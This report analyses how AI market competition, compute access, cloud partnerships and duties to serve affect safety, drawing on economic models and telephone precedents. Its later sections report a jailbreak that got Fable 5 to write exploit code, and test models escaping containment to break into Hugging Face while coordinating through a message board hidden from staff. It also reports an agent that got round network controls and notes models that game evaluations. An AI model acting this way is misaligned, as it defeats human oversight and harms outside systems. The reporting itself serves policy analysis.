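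Competition can lead more or fewer firms to release early than would maximise their joint profit. If tests are reliable and an early release would lose money on average, the firms would earn more together by waiting, but each may still release early to gain market share or because it expects the other to do so. If tests are poor and the two products are very similar, too few firms may release early, because each prefers to let its rival release first and find out whether both products are safe. This second outcome may not be bad for the public, because when a catastrophe would be very harmful, it is usually best for society that neither firm releases early.

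Sharing weakens one cause of early release and strengthens the other. Interoperability makes it easier for customers to leave the firm that arrived first, which reduces the advantage of being early. But firms that build on the same models or research end up with more similar products, and Choi and colleagues find that similarity makes a premature race more likely. Being first is most valuable when the rival's product is also safe, because an unsafe rival would have to leave the market anyway. When the products are similar, a firm whose own product is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too.

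They also show how liability and prices interact. A single firm has the incentive to release at the right time if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. Suppose a firm receives 20 per cent of the benefit as profit and bears 20 per cent of any harm. A price cap that cut its profit to 10 per cent of the benefit, without changing its liability, would make it more cautious about releasing than the public would want. With two firms, competition could still push them to release too early.

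### When rivals slow down together

Developers can watch one another and change speed, which the models above mostly leave out. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed, from 0 to 1, at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, and danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate *β*. The paper summarises the danger from racing in one number, the effective hazard *λ*.

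| Effective hazard | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | They race. Permanently keeping pace with safety knowledge is not an equilibrium. |
| Between the two thresholds | They may race or keep pace with safety knowledge, depending on what each expects of the other. |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | They can keep pace with safety knowledge. Racing whatever happens is not an equilibrium. |

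In one of the paper's examples, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *λ* is 0.9. Because *λ* falls between the thresholds of 0.5 and 1, the firms could either race or slow down. Both would prefer the slower pace, but a firm that slows down alone only loses its lead.

An access right could help the firms escape an all-out race. Suppose it made progress less profitable for the firm that achieved it and less harmful to its rival, so that *α* fell to 1.5 and *β* to 0.5. The lower threshold would stay at 0.5, but the upper one would fall to 0.75, so firms facing a hazard of 0.9 would no longer be stuck in the race. This is an application of the model rather than one of its results, and it requires both *α* and *β* to fall. If the hazard were constant and access reduced only *β*, racing together would become more profitable and a slower pace harder to sustain.

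Hidden progress makes restraint harder. A firm that keeps its internal models secret until release can speed up unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for intermediate levels of danger, a slower pace can last only if the delay before the rival responds is short enough. Customer access does not shorten this delay, because customers see only released models. External evaluators working inside the developer could shorten it if they are allowed to report what they find.

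*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, considers firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race ends at or before a predictable point, provided that the danger eventually outweighs the gain from getting ahead. If detection is slow enough, both may continue until a disaster is certain. But when firms doubt each other's rationality, faster detection can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which may prevent them from stopping at once. A further increase in detection speed removes this temptation.

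This does not necessarily contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes the race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose once and cannot respond to what a rival does. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives them a reason to hurry, but by the time they see that a rival has slowed down, they can no longer change their choice.

One developer's restraint achieves little without a rule or a credible way to respond. If one of Gan's three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The risk falls to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. Gan is therefore sceptical of voluntary pledges, including the White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

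### Breaking up a developer or separating its layers

Structural separation could leave the number of frontier developers unchanged, as it would if Google had to sell either its cloud business or its frontier models. It could still affect the race by changing what a developer has to lose. If a developer inside Google caused a catastrophe, it would put Google's profitable search and advertising business at risk. As a separate company, the developer would have a smaller *B*, so in Gan's model the prize would matter more and it would race harder. The change would be smaller if the same shareholders owned both companies and kept their managers cautious.

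Separation could also change the number of developers indirectly. Independent cloud companies might rent chips to newcomers that Google or Amazon would have turned away, but a developer that lost its parent's money might close or merge with a competitor.

A horizontal break-up adds a developer by design. In Gan's main scenario, adding a third developer raises the risk by 22 percentage points, and adding a fourth raises it by another six. Those figures probably overstate the initial effect of a break-up, because Gan gives every new developer as much compute as the existing ones. Successor companies would have to divide the old company's chips, so each would progress more slowly at first. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's resources fixed and still find that fragmentation increases the danger.

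The effect would also depend on which company the government split. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know one another's capabilities, splitting the leader into two equally capable companies reduces both its lead and the winner's safety to zero. Splitting the third-place company changes neither. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge instead, which would make the race safer in most versions of their model but would leave customers with fewer suppliers and less protection against high prices.

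## Would guaranteed access to computing power buy more safety?

Developers use the same chips to make their models more capable and to make them safer. A rule that guaranteed them cheap compute would help with both, and faster progress in capability could do more harm than the extra safety work prevents. The outcome depends on how much each kind of work benefits from more compute, and on who gets the compute.

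### Cloud companies as suppliers and shareholders

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, much of it from companies that also train models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before.

Cloud companies also help pay for the compute they sell. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on contracts and internal documents that the companies supplied up to September 2024. In a typical deal, the cloud company buys a stake in the developer, which promises to spend much of the money on that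 company's cloud. The cloud company also receives a share of the developer's revenue, and the developer gets discounted compute. One cloud company noted that it could resell the hardware or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

These promises have grown since early 2025, when Anthropic had publicly committed at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google. In late 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), it owed at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity.

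Cloud companies' stakes in AI developers bring them little formal control. Fortune (2026) reports estimates that Amazon owns a mid-to-high-teens percentage of Anthropic. But Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its planned share sale, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Cloud companies probably have more influence through their contracts, some of which gave them advance notice of important decisions or restricted the developer's dealings with other cloud companies.

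Smaller developers had trouble getting compute at all. In 2023 one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity but couldn't sign long contracts. According to another document, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips. FTC staff did not know whether the start-ups' position had since improved. An equal-access rule would be meant for start-ups like these.

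### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which developers buy compute at a price that a third party, such as a government, can influence. Each developer divides its compute between performance, which improves its chance of winning a race, and safety, which makes it less likely to cause a disaster that hurts everyone.

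A developer that spends *X*ₚ units of compute on performance and *X*ₛ on safety achieves

*p* = *BX*ₚ^*β* and *s* = *AX*ₛ^*α*/*p*^*θ*.

*p* is performance and *s* is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of work are, while *α* and *β* measure how quickly their results improve with compute. The most important number is *θ*, which measures how much harder a model becomes to make safe as its performance improves. *θ* could be zero or negative in a market where only safe products perform well, as may be true of self-driving cars.

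Suppose cheaper compute leads a developer to multiply both budgets by *c*. The extra safety work multiplies *s* by *c*^*α*, but the extra performance divides it by *c*^(*θβ*). Overall, *s* changes by a factor of

*c*^(*α* − *θβ*),

so the developer becomes safer only if *α* is greater than *θβ*. When *θ* is 1, this means that safety must scale faster with compute than performance does. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition holds when identical developers are free to change how they divide their compute. They checked this by computer for many combinations of values, but did not prove it.

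Here is one case each way, with invented numbers. Two identical developers each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so the chance that at least one does is 19 per cent. Each would lose half the value of winning if a disaster happened. *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and the price of compute then halves.

| | Weak trade-off (*θ* = 0.5) | Strong trade-off (*θ* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spent on performance | +110% | +79% |
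| Compute spent on safety | +84% | +109% |
| Safety's share of compute | 33% → 30% | 50% → 54% |
| Chance of disaster | 19.0% → 17.2% | 19.0% → 20.1% |

When the trade-off is strong, developers more than double their safety work and give it a larger share of their compute, yet a disaster becomes more likely. When it is weak, safety gets a smaller share of compute, but the risk of disaster falls. A regulator that used safety's share of compute to judge whether the policy reduced risk would therefore be wrong in both cases.

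In the model, no firm can enter or leave the race, but cheap compute would presumably attract newcomers. That matters because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources can make a concentrated industry safer but a fragmented one more dangerous. Developers in the model can also buy as much compute as they want at the going price, which they cannot do when chips are scarce.

### A large discount for one developer

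Jensen and colleagues also find that a third party can make disaster as unlikely as it wants by giving a single developer cheap enough compute. That developer's rivals can no longer compete seriously, so it can stop worrying about speed and spend the compute on safety.

The discount has to be huge, however. In the example with the strong trade-off, halving the price for only one developer raises the chance of disaster slightly, from 19 to 19.3 per cent, because that developer buys more performance and its rival isn't discouraged much. A discount of 96 per cent lowers the chance to about 17 per cent, and a discount of about 99.9 per cent lowers it to 11 per cent. The result also assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If a developer wants more capable AI for its own sake, it may keep pushing for performance after its rivals have given up.

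A nondiscrimination rule would forbid such a subsidy, since its purpose is to charge similar customers very different prices. That seems a small loss because real discounts are far smaller, as far as outsiders can tell, although the exact rates are secret. FTC staff found that some partners' discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, and Google advertised about 56 per cent off some chips for a three-year commitment. Cloud companies also support rival developers, so their discounts are more like a general price cut than a subsidy to one developer.

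A government that did want to pick a winner might choose the wrong one, even if it picked the developer that worries most about disaster. Jensen and colleagues find that helping this developer can backfire because its less worried rival may cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer's extra safety work may not make up for that. Helping the careful developer works more reliably when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

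### How much compute do developers spend on safety?

The sign of *α* − *θβ* is an empirical question, and the evidence is limited. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. They rely on two papers from 2021 and 2022, which suggest that results on some safety benchmarks improve steadily with scale. Those papers tested whether language models were helpful and harmless in conversation, so they provide little evidence about *θ* for models that can act on their own for hours.

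More recent evidence suggests that *θ* is above zero, at least for testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. If so, a more capable model needs more testing for the same assurance. But nobody can estimate *θ* from this observation, and cheaper compute becomes harmful only if *θ* exceeds a certain value, which is 1 in the example.

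The share of compute that goes to safety is also unclear. Epoch AI's estimates do not separate safety work from other research. Some work would be hard to classify because it makes models both safer and more useful. The compute used to monitor a model in use could also count as part of serving customers.

OpenAI did once promise a figure. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to a new alignment team over four years. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk quickly, because Epoch AI estimates that its compute grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. A fifth of what it was using at the first date would be just over 1 per cent of what it used at the second. (The compute it had "secured" may have included chips that had not yet arrived, which would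 make the share larger.)

Published research is a poor substitute for such figures. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classifies developers' research posts by subject, but commenters pointed out that it had missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear on a separate website. Developers also don't publish most of their work on making language models more capable, so safety makes up a larger share of their published research than of all their research. The number of posts is also no guide to compute use, because one experiment may need thousands of times more compute than another.

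### Equal access, public compute or conditional access?

Governments could try to use compute to improve safety in at least three ways. They could give all developers the same access, reserve public compute for safety researchers, or offer cheap compute only to developers that meet safety conditions. The figures in this rough comparison come from applying Jensen and colleagues' model to the invented numbers in the example above, and are not among the model's published results.

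| Policy | Chance of disaster, weak trade-off | Chance of disaster, strong trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Half-price compute for both developers | 17.2% | 20.1% |
| Public research that makes safety compute 25% more productive | 16.7% | 17.6% |
| Half price only for developers with a 95% chance of not causing a disaster | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Equal access is the only one of the three that can make matters worse here. It might also do little for start-ups, because a nondiscrimination rule normally allows discounts for large orders and long contracts, and start-ups cannot commit to either. If the rule banned these discounts, cloud companies would be less certain of future sales and might build fewer data centres.

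Public compute for safety researchers lowers the risk in both cases because it doesn't directly improve performance. In the model, it raises *A*, so every developer gets more safety from the same compute. Developers respond by doing somewhat less safety work themselves. If they had kept their budgets unchanged, the risk would have fallen further, to 15.7 per cent. Research that reduced *θ* could be even more valuable, because cheap compute could then lower the risk instead of raising it.

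The main weakness of guaranteeing computing power is that outside researchers may be unable to produce anything developers will use. A researcher with plenty of chips but no access to a frontier model's weights has to study weaker models, and the findings may not carry over to frontier ones. Public compute could therefore be much more useful if researchers also had a right to study the leading models. Someone would also have to check that recipients were working on safety.

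Conditional access does best in the table, partly because of how the calculation is set up: if both developers reach 95 per cent, the chance of disaster must be 9.8 per cent. The calculation does show that each developer would accept the offer whatever the other did, because half-price compute is worth more to it than the extra safety work costs. Jensen and colleagues suggest such contracts as a subject for future research.

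Nobody can certify that a developer has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, so a government would have to set conditions it can check, such as whether a developer secures its weights or lets outsiders test a model before release. Setting a minimum share of compute for safety would be simpler, but the first table shows that a developer's share may reveal little about its safety. Developers that don't need the discount, such as Google, which has its own chips, could decline it and avoid the conditions unless the government made them compulsory.

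### Would separation starve safety research?

Narechania and Sitaraman's proposal to separate cloud companies from models would end most of these partnerships. In 2024, this might have left Anthropic and OpenAI short of money for everything, including safety. FTC staff described cloud companies as "by far the largest" source of funding and compute for the developers they studied.

Anthropic, at least, now depends much less on the cloud companies for money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It could keep paying its safety researchers even if Amazon and Google had to sell their stakes to other investors. Those investors might not want it to, but it isn't clear that the cloud companies were paying for caution either.

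Anthropic's spending commitments to cloud providers could threaten safety funding more than the loss of their investment would. It has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft more than twice as much as it has in the bank, and it would owe the money even if sales fell. Research staff whose work brings in no revenue would then be an obvious target for cuts. However, a developer with paid-for chips and too few customers can run safety experiments on them at almost no extra cost. A separation order that dealt only with shares would leave these contracts in place.

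Separation could also make a developer's supply of compute more secure. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX, a competitor, $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. A cloud company without its own models would have less reason to cancel. A developer that may lose its chips in three months has good reason to use them on whatever it can sell soonest, and is likely to postpone long safety projects.

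Google DeepMind would have the hardest time after a separation, because it relies on its parent for compute and has no comparable cash reserve from outside investors. It would have to raise money and rent chips at market prices while competing with developers that already had theirs. A court could reduce this difficulty by requiring Google to transfer cash and several years of computing capacity with the business. Even then, safety research would have to compete for a fixed budget that a very profitable parent could no longer increase.

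## Could a developer with a duty to serve still refuse dangerous customers?

Besides spending money and chips on safety, developers limit misuse by choosing and monitoring their customers. A duty to serve would take away some of that choice. A security exception would restore it, but a developer could also use the exception to turn away a competitor.

The draft statute by Ramzanali and Rajan would let developers refuse dangerous customers. It would also make developers publish their policies on denying service, which would help a rejected customer show that a developer had broken its own rules. But the draft doesn't specify which agency would enforce it, so it is unclear who would judge whether a developer's fear of misuse was genuine.

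### Caution and exclusion can look alike

A penalty for wrongful refusals would discourage abuse of the exception, but it would also discourage caution. A developer that cares only about profit refuses a customer when

*q*·*h* + *d* > *m* + (1 − *q*)·*F*.

Here *q* is the chance that the customer is dangerous and *h* is the part of the resulting harm that the developer would bear. Serving the customer earns the developer *m* but costs it *d* in sales lost to that customer's products. *F* is the penalty for refusing someone who turns out to be harmless.

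In a hypothetical example, a dangerous customer would cause $1 billion of harm, and the developer would bear $100 million of it. The developer earns $1 million in profit from each customer and loses $5 million in sales if it serves a competitor.

| Customer | Developer refuses, with no penalty | Developer refuses, with a $10 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | If the chance of danger is above 1% | If the chance of danger is above 10% |
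| Competitor | Always | If the chance of danger is above about 5.5% |

The penalty makes the developer serve harmless competitors, as intended. But it also makes the developer accept ordinary customers who are up to ten times as likely to be dangerous as those it accepted before. The public would prefer the developer to become stricter, because other people bear the remaining $900 million of harm.

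One way round this is to let somebody else decide what is dangerous. American regulators eventually did that with telephones.

### How AT&T lost its veto

For decades AT&T's tariffs, the terms of service it filed with the FCC, barred customers from attaching anything to their telephones that AT&T had not supplied. AT&T argued that outside equipment could harm the network. The ban also protected AT&T's own factories from competition.

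The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing a call. The FCC sided with AT&T against it because it made the caller harder to understand. In 1956 a federal appeals court overruled the FCC, noting that a caller could get the same effect with a cupped hand. The court protected uses of the telephone that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1977) was still quoting that test 21 years later. Tran (2019) describes the ruling as a turning point after a century of Bell control over attachments, but AT&T kept most of its ban on them.

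The next challenge came from Thomas Carter, a Texan whose Carterfone let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone. The user put the telephone handset in a cradle, and the device passed sound between the phone and the radio without connecting them electrically. Carter had sold about 3,500 by 1966, according to the website History of Computer Communications, but telephone companies threatened to disconnect customers who used one. The companies said the device could harm the service and interfered with their responsibility for the whole connection.

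Carter sued, and the court referred the dispute to the FCC. Its decision, *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), found AT&T's restrictions unlawful. AT&T could still set reasonable technical standards or keep out devices that "actually cause harm", in the words of a later FCC order.

In response, AT&T let customers attach their own equipment, but only through a protective device that the telephone company supplied, and it required them to use the company's unit for dialling. Critics complained to the FCC that this excluded other firms' dialling units whether or not they were harmful.

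A panel of the National Academy of Sciences (1970) agreed with AT&T that uncontrolled connection would harm the network. Faulty equipment could put dangerous voltages on the line, drown out other calls or send false control signals. But the panel thought that technical standards and certification could provide enough protection without AT&T's device.

Regulators disagreed about the evidence from actual use. State regulators studied 1,523 problems with customers' equipment, using data they had to request from AT&T, and concluded in 1973 that the equipment had made service worse. History of Computer Communications reports that the FCC reviewed the data five weeks later and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own.

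In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme. A manufacturer that showed its equipment met published specifications could sell it to anyone, and customers could plug it in without AT&T's permission or protective device. North Carolina challenged the programme, but an appeals court upheld it in 1977. The FCC later let private bodies certify equipment.

The telephone case is a good precedent for taking the decision away from a company that benefits from refusing. But the change took nine years from the Carterfone ruling, far longer than any model stays at the frontier. Telephones are also easier to certify than customers, because an engineer can measure one telephone's voltage and expect the next one off the production line to match, whereas a customer can pass every check and misuse the model a week later.

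### What went wrong with telephone signalling

Telephone companies were less careful about connecting to one another. They use a system called SS7 to set up calls, deliver text messages and find customers travelling abroad. Engineers designed it in the 1970s for a small group of companies that trusted each other, so a network generally acted on another network's messages without checking who had sent them.

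Competition and mobile roaming then gave hundreds of companies access to SS7, and some leased their access to others. An outsider with access could locate a phone or redirect its text messages. German researchers demonstrated such attacks publicly in 2014. In 2017 thieves emptied the accounts of German bank customers after intercepting security codes the banks had sent by text. Many operators have installed filters, but a full fix would require networks around the world to change together. In 2025 Ofcom banned British operators from leasing out the network addresses that such attacks rely on.

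Access obligations were only partly responsible for SS7's security problems, since the original design was insecure and many operators connected voluntarily. Still, SS7 shows that it is dangerous to open a system before adding identity checks, and that vetting direct customers is not enough if they can resell their access. An AI developer with a duty to serve would need to know who was using its model through a reseller, or require the reseller to find out.

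### Who gets Mythos?

The best-known case of restricted access began in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and did not plan to make it generally available. Instead, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

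Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and announced places for about 150 more organisations. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack on their software could affect over 100 million people.

A week later Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which came with classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. This lets a developer refuse a dangerous use without refusing the customer, so it would fit a duty to serve fairly well. The duty could cover the guarded version for everyone and the less guarded one only for customers who qualify.

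Anthropic has kept this division. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that vetted organisations can apply through programmes for security teams and life scientists. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the security programme's three levels.

| Level | Main uses | Who may apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
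| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Applicants to this programme learn in advance what evidence they need, as they do in the FCC's registration programme. But here Anthropic writes the criteria and judges the applications. It can also withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies.

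### Does restricted release favour large companies?

Soon after Project Glasswing launched, Madhavi Singh argued that it might break American antitrust law. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser, and the security company CrowdStrike also had access, while smaller browser makers and security companies did not. The partners were also sharing information with one another, which can help competitors coordinate. Singh suspected that security might be a pretext, and recalled that OpenAI had withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019 over dangers that proved smaller than expected.

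The flaws that Mythos found make the danger more credible this time, although the count of those flaws comes from Anthropic. Starting with the most widely used software was a sensible way to protect the most people quickly. But a good reason to restrict access in April may not be good enough a year later. Singh suggests that the companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, an advance opinion on whether it would challenge their plans. The department could then examine how long the exclusivity should last and what information the partners may share.

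Anthropic has since answered part of the complaint by opening applications to individuals and small firms. A small testing firm without established credentials can qualify for Red Team Access once it has been registered for a year, if it has two certified testers and can document recent work.

Firms that want to sell security services face a harder test. They need Anthropic's separate approval for each service or product, and they cannot yet offer one that lets customers prompt the model directly. Anthropic sells its own product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, so it is deciding which potential competitors may use the same model. AT&T had the same conflict of interest when it judged other companies' telephones, though the conflict does not show that Anthropic has treated any firm unfairly.

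### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor may also want access so that it can copy the model through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers to many questions and training another model to answer in the same way. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival that distills the model can acquire some of its abilities without paying for the research behind them.

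Developers usually forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. To enforce this, they look for signs such as huge numbers of similar questions or groups of linked accounts, and cut off the customers responsible. Such copying already happens without any access obligation, so an obligation would matter mainly when the developer would otherwise have spotted the copier and refused to serve it.

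Copying a model by training another on its answers can remove safeguards, because the copy does not come with the classifiers and monitoring around the original. The copy may learn to refuse some dangerous requests, but its owner can train it to stop refusing.

Distillation also reduces the return on research. Suppose a discovery costs $300 million and brings in $50 million a month until competitors catch up. If they need nine months, the developer gains $150 million. If distillation lets them catch up in four, it loses $100 million. A lower return would discourage work on safety features that customers pay for, but it would also weaken developers' incentive to race, and copying could make competitors' products safer.

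An access law could let developers keep their bans on distillation, but the bans could become a pretext for refusing competitors. Ramzanali and Rajan report that in January 2026 Anthropic restricted its competitor xAI's use of Claude through the coding tool Cursor. They consider this an abuse of Anthropic's position. A developer in that situation could say that it feared distillation, and an outsider would need its usage records to check that claim.

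### Researchers need a different kind of access

Safety researchers may need to examine a model's weights, test it with its safeguards switched off or learn how the developer trained it. Few customers need this kind of access, and offering it to all of them would be dangerous. Researchers don't need low prices or unlimited use. Giving a limited number of them a right to this access would leave the developer free to choose its customers and set its prices, so it should do much less damage to investment than a duty to serve competitors.

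Deciding how much access is enough is difficult. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that the EU's code of practice calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define it. Evaluators will also need deeper access as models become more sophisticated. Some developers have let outside evaluators work inside the company, but such arrangements can serve only a few people.

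Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a way to reach many more researchers. Within one to three months of releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to publish the weights of a small "analog" model, trained on the same data and distilled from the large one. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 per cent as many parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Researchers could study it freely, and the developer could apply any methods that worked to the original.

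By one estimate, an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a frontier model. An analog of a trillion-parameter model could have up to 50 billion parameters, which would cost more but still be a small part of the total cost.

It is less certain that findings from an analog would carry over to the original model. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers suppressed a hidden, harmful behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters by adjusting its internal activity. When they transferred the adjustment to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the behaviour fell from almost 100 per cent of trials to under 5 per cent. Another team transferred adjustments from a 1-billion-parameter model to one eight times as large. Analogs would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the originals, a wider gap than in either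 experiment, so these results don't yet establish that the method would work. Upadhyay and colleagues also acknowledge that some behaviours may appear only in the largest models.

Analogs could also help competitors, because each would be a free distillation of the leading model with documentation of its training. The size limit is meant to make analogs poor substitutes for the original, and developers would have to check them for dangerous uses before publishing them. But once an analog's weights were published, nobody could withdraw it if it turned out to be dangerous.

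### Eighteen days of export controls

Governments can also decide who may use a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the United States ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

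The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small because every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Amazon is both a supplier to Anthropic and a competitor. Nothing suggests that it reported the problem to hurt Anthropic, but a regulator that acts on such reports should expect some competitors to have mixed motives.

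The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often, which made the product less useful to customers.

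The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the federal government now licenses frontier models in practice. An executive order of 2 June had explicitly disclaimed mandatory licensing. But on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for permission to release the model widely. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

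OpenAI agreed to the request, so this was not licensing in the legal sense. But it had good reason to agree, because its competitor had just lost two models overnight. The government completed its framework for reviewing new models in August but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning institute, fears that a president could use such power to favour political allies or particular developers. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. Anthropic likewise supports a power to block unsafe releases, under what its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls a transparent and fair statutory process.

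### Who should decide a refusal?

The developer can act fastest, because it sees suspicious requests as they arrive. It should probably be able to suspend a customer at once, with no penalty if it has followed published criteria. In the example above, removing the penalty would bring the threshold for refusing ordinary customers back from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. But even a short suspension can drive away the customer's users, as Windsurf found, so the developer should have to give reasons and pass the case to an independent body within days.

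An independent certifier is better suited to routine applications. It could check a customer's identity, qualifications and security, and one certificate could be valid for every developer. Anthropic's approval, by contrast, does not extend to a customer's other accounts. But a certifier could not see what the customer did afterwards, so the developer would still have to monitor use.

A regulator could hear appeals and consider secret intelligence that a private certifier could not see. It would need to publish its own criteria. RUSI contrasts the American review of new models, which relies on a classified threshold, with the EU's AI Act, which sets out when officials may demand information from a developer or evaluate its model.

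Anthropic is drafting one possible set of criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The criteria would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first criterion, so an agreed threshold might have prevented the June shutdown, or at least forced the government to explain it.

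These companies also compete with the firms the criteria might exclude, so a regulator should approve the final version, as FERC does with reliability standards for the electricity grid. The FCC's registration rules covered the telephone companies' own equipment as well as their competitors'. Under a similar rule for AI, Claude Security would have to pass the same test as any outside product built to use Mythos.

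## Have today's leading developers used their market power for safety?

A developer with large profits and few close rivals can afford to slow down when its models become dangerous. If developers behave that way, a remedy that takes away their profits may also make them less cautious. Vipra and Korinek made a mild version of this argument, suggesting that firms under less competitive pressure may release models less hastily.

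Two of the leading developers slowed some of their work in 2026, which provides some evidence for testing the argument that market power leads developers to invest in safety. If the argument is right, rich developers should take expensive precautions before an accident rather than after one, and the richest should take the most, but neither has clearly happened.

### Precautions before and after an accident

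Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A developer can still sell a model with safeguards, so stopping a training run is a greater sacrifice. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had never stopped a training run for safety reasons before the summer of 2026.

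That July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers, and into four other services. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents had been working together for months by leaving notes on a message board that staff did not know about. OpenAI had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Hugging Face's chief executive called keeping track of agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring".

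OpenAI could easily have afforded to read the logs, but no customer could tell whether it did.

OpenAI then stopped work three times. It described the first two in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported the third in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

| When (2026) | What had happened | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
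| July | Models broke into Hugging Face during a test. | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, until it had checked each one |
| By mid-August | Tests also suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "critical" hacking ability. | Reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer |
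| 20 September to 1 October | An agent in training got round the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |

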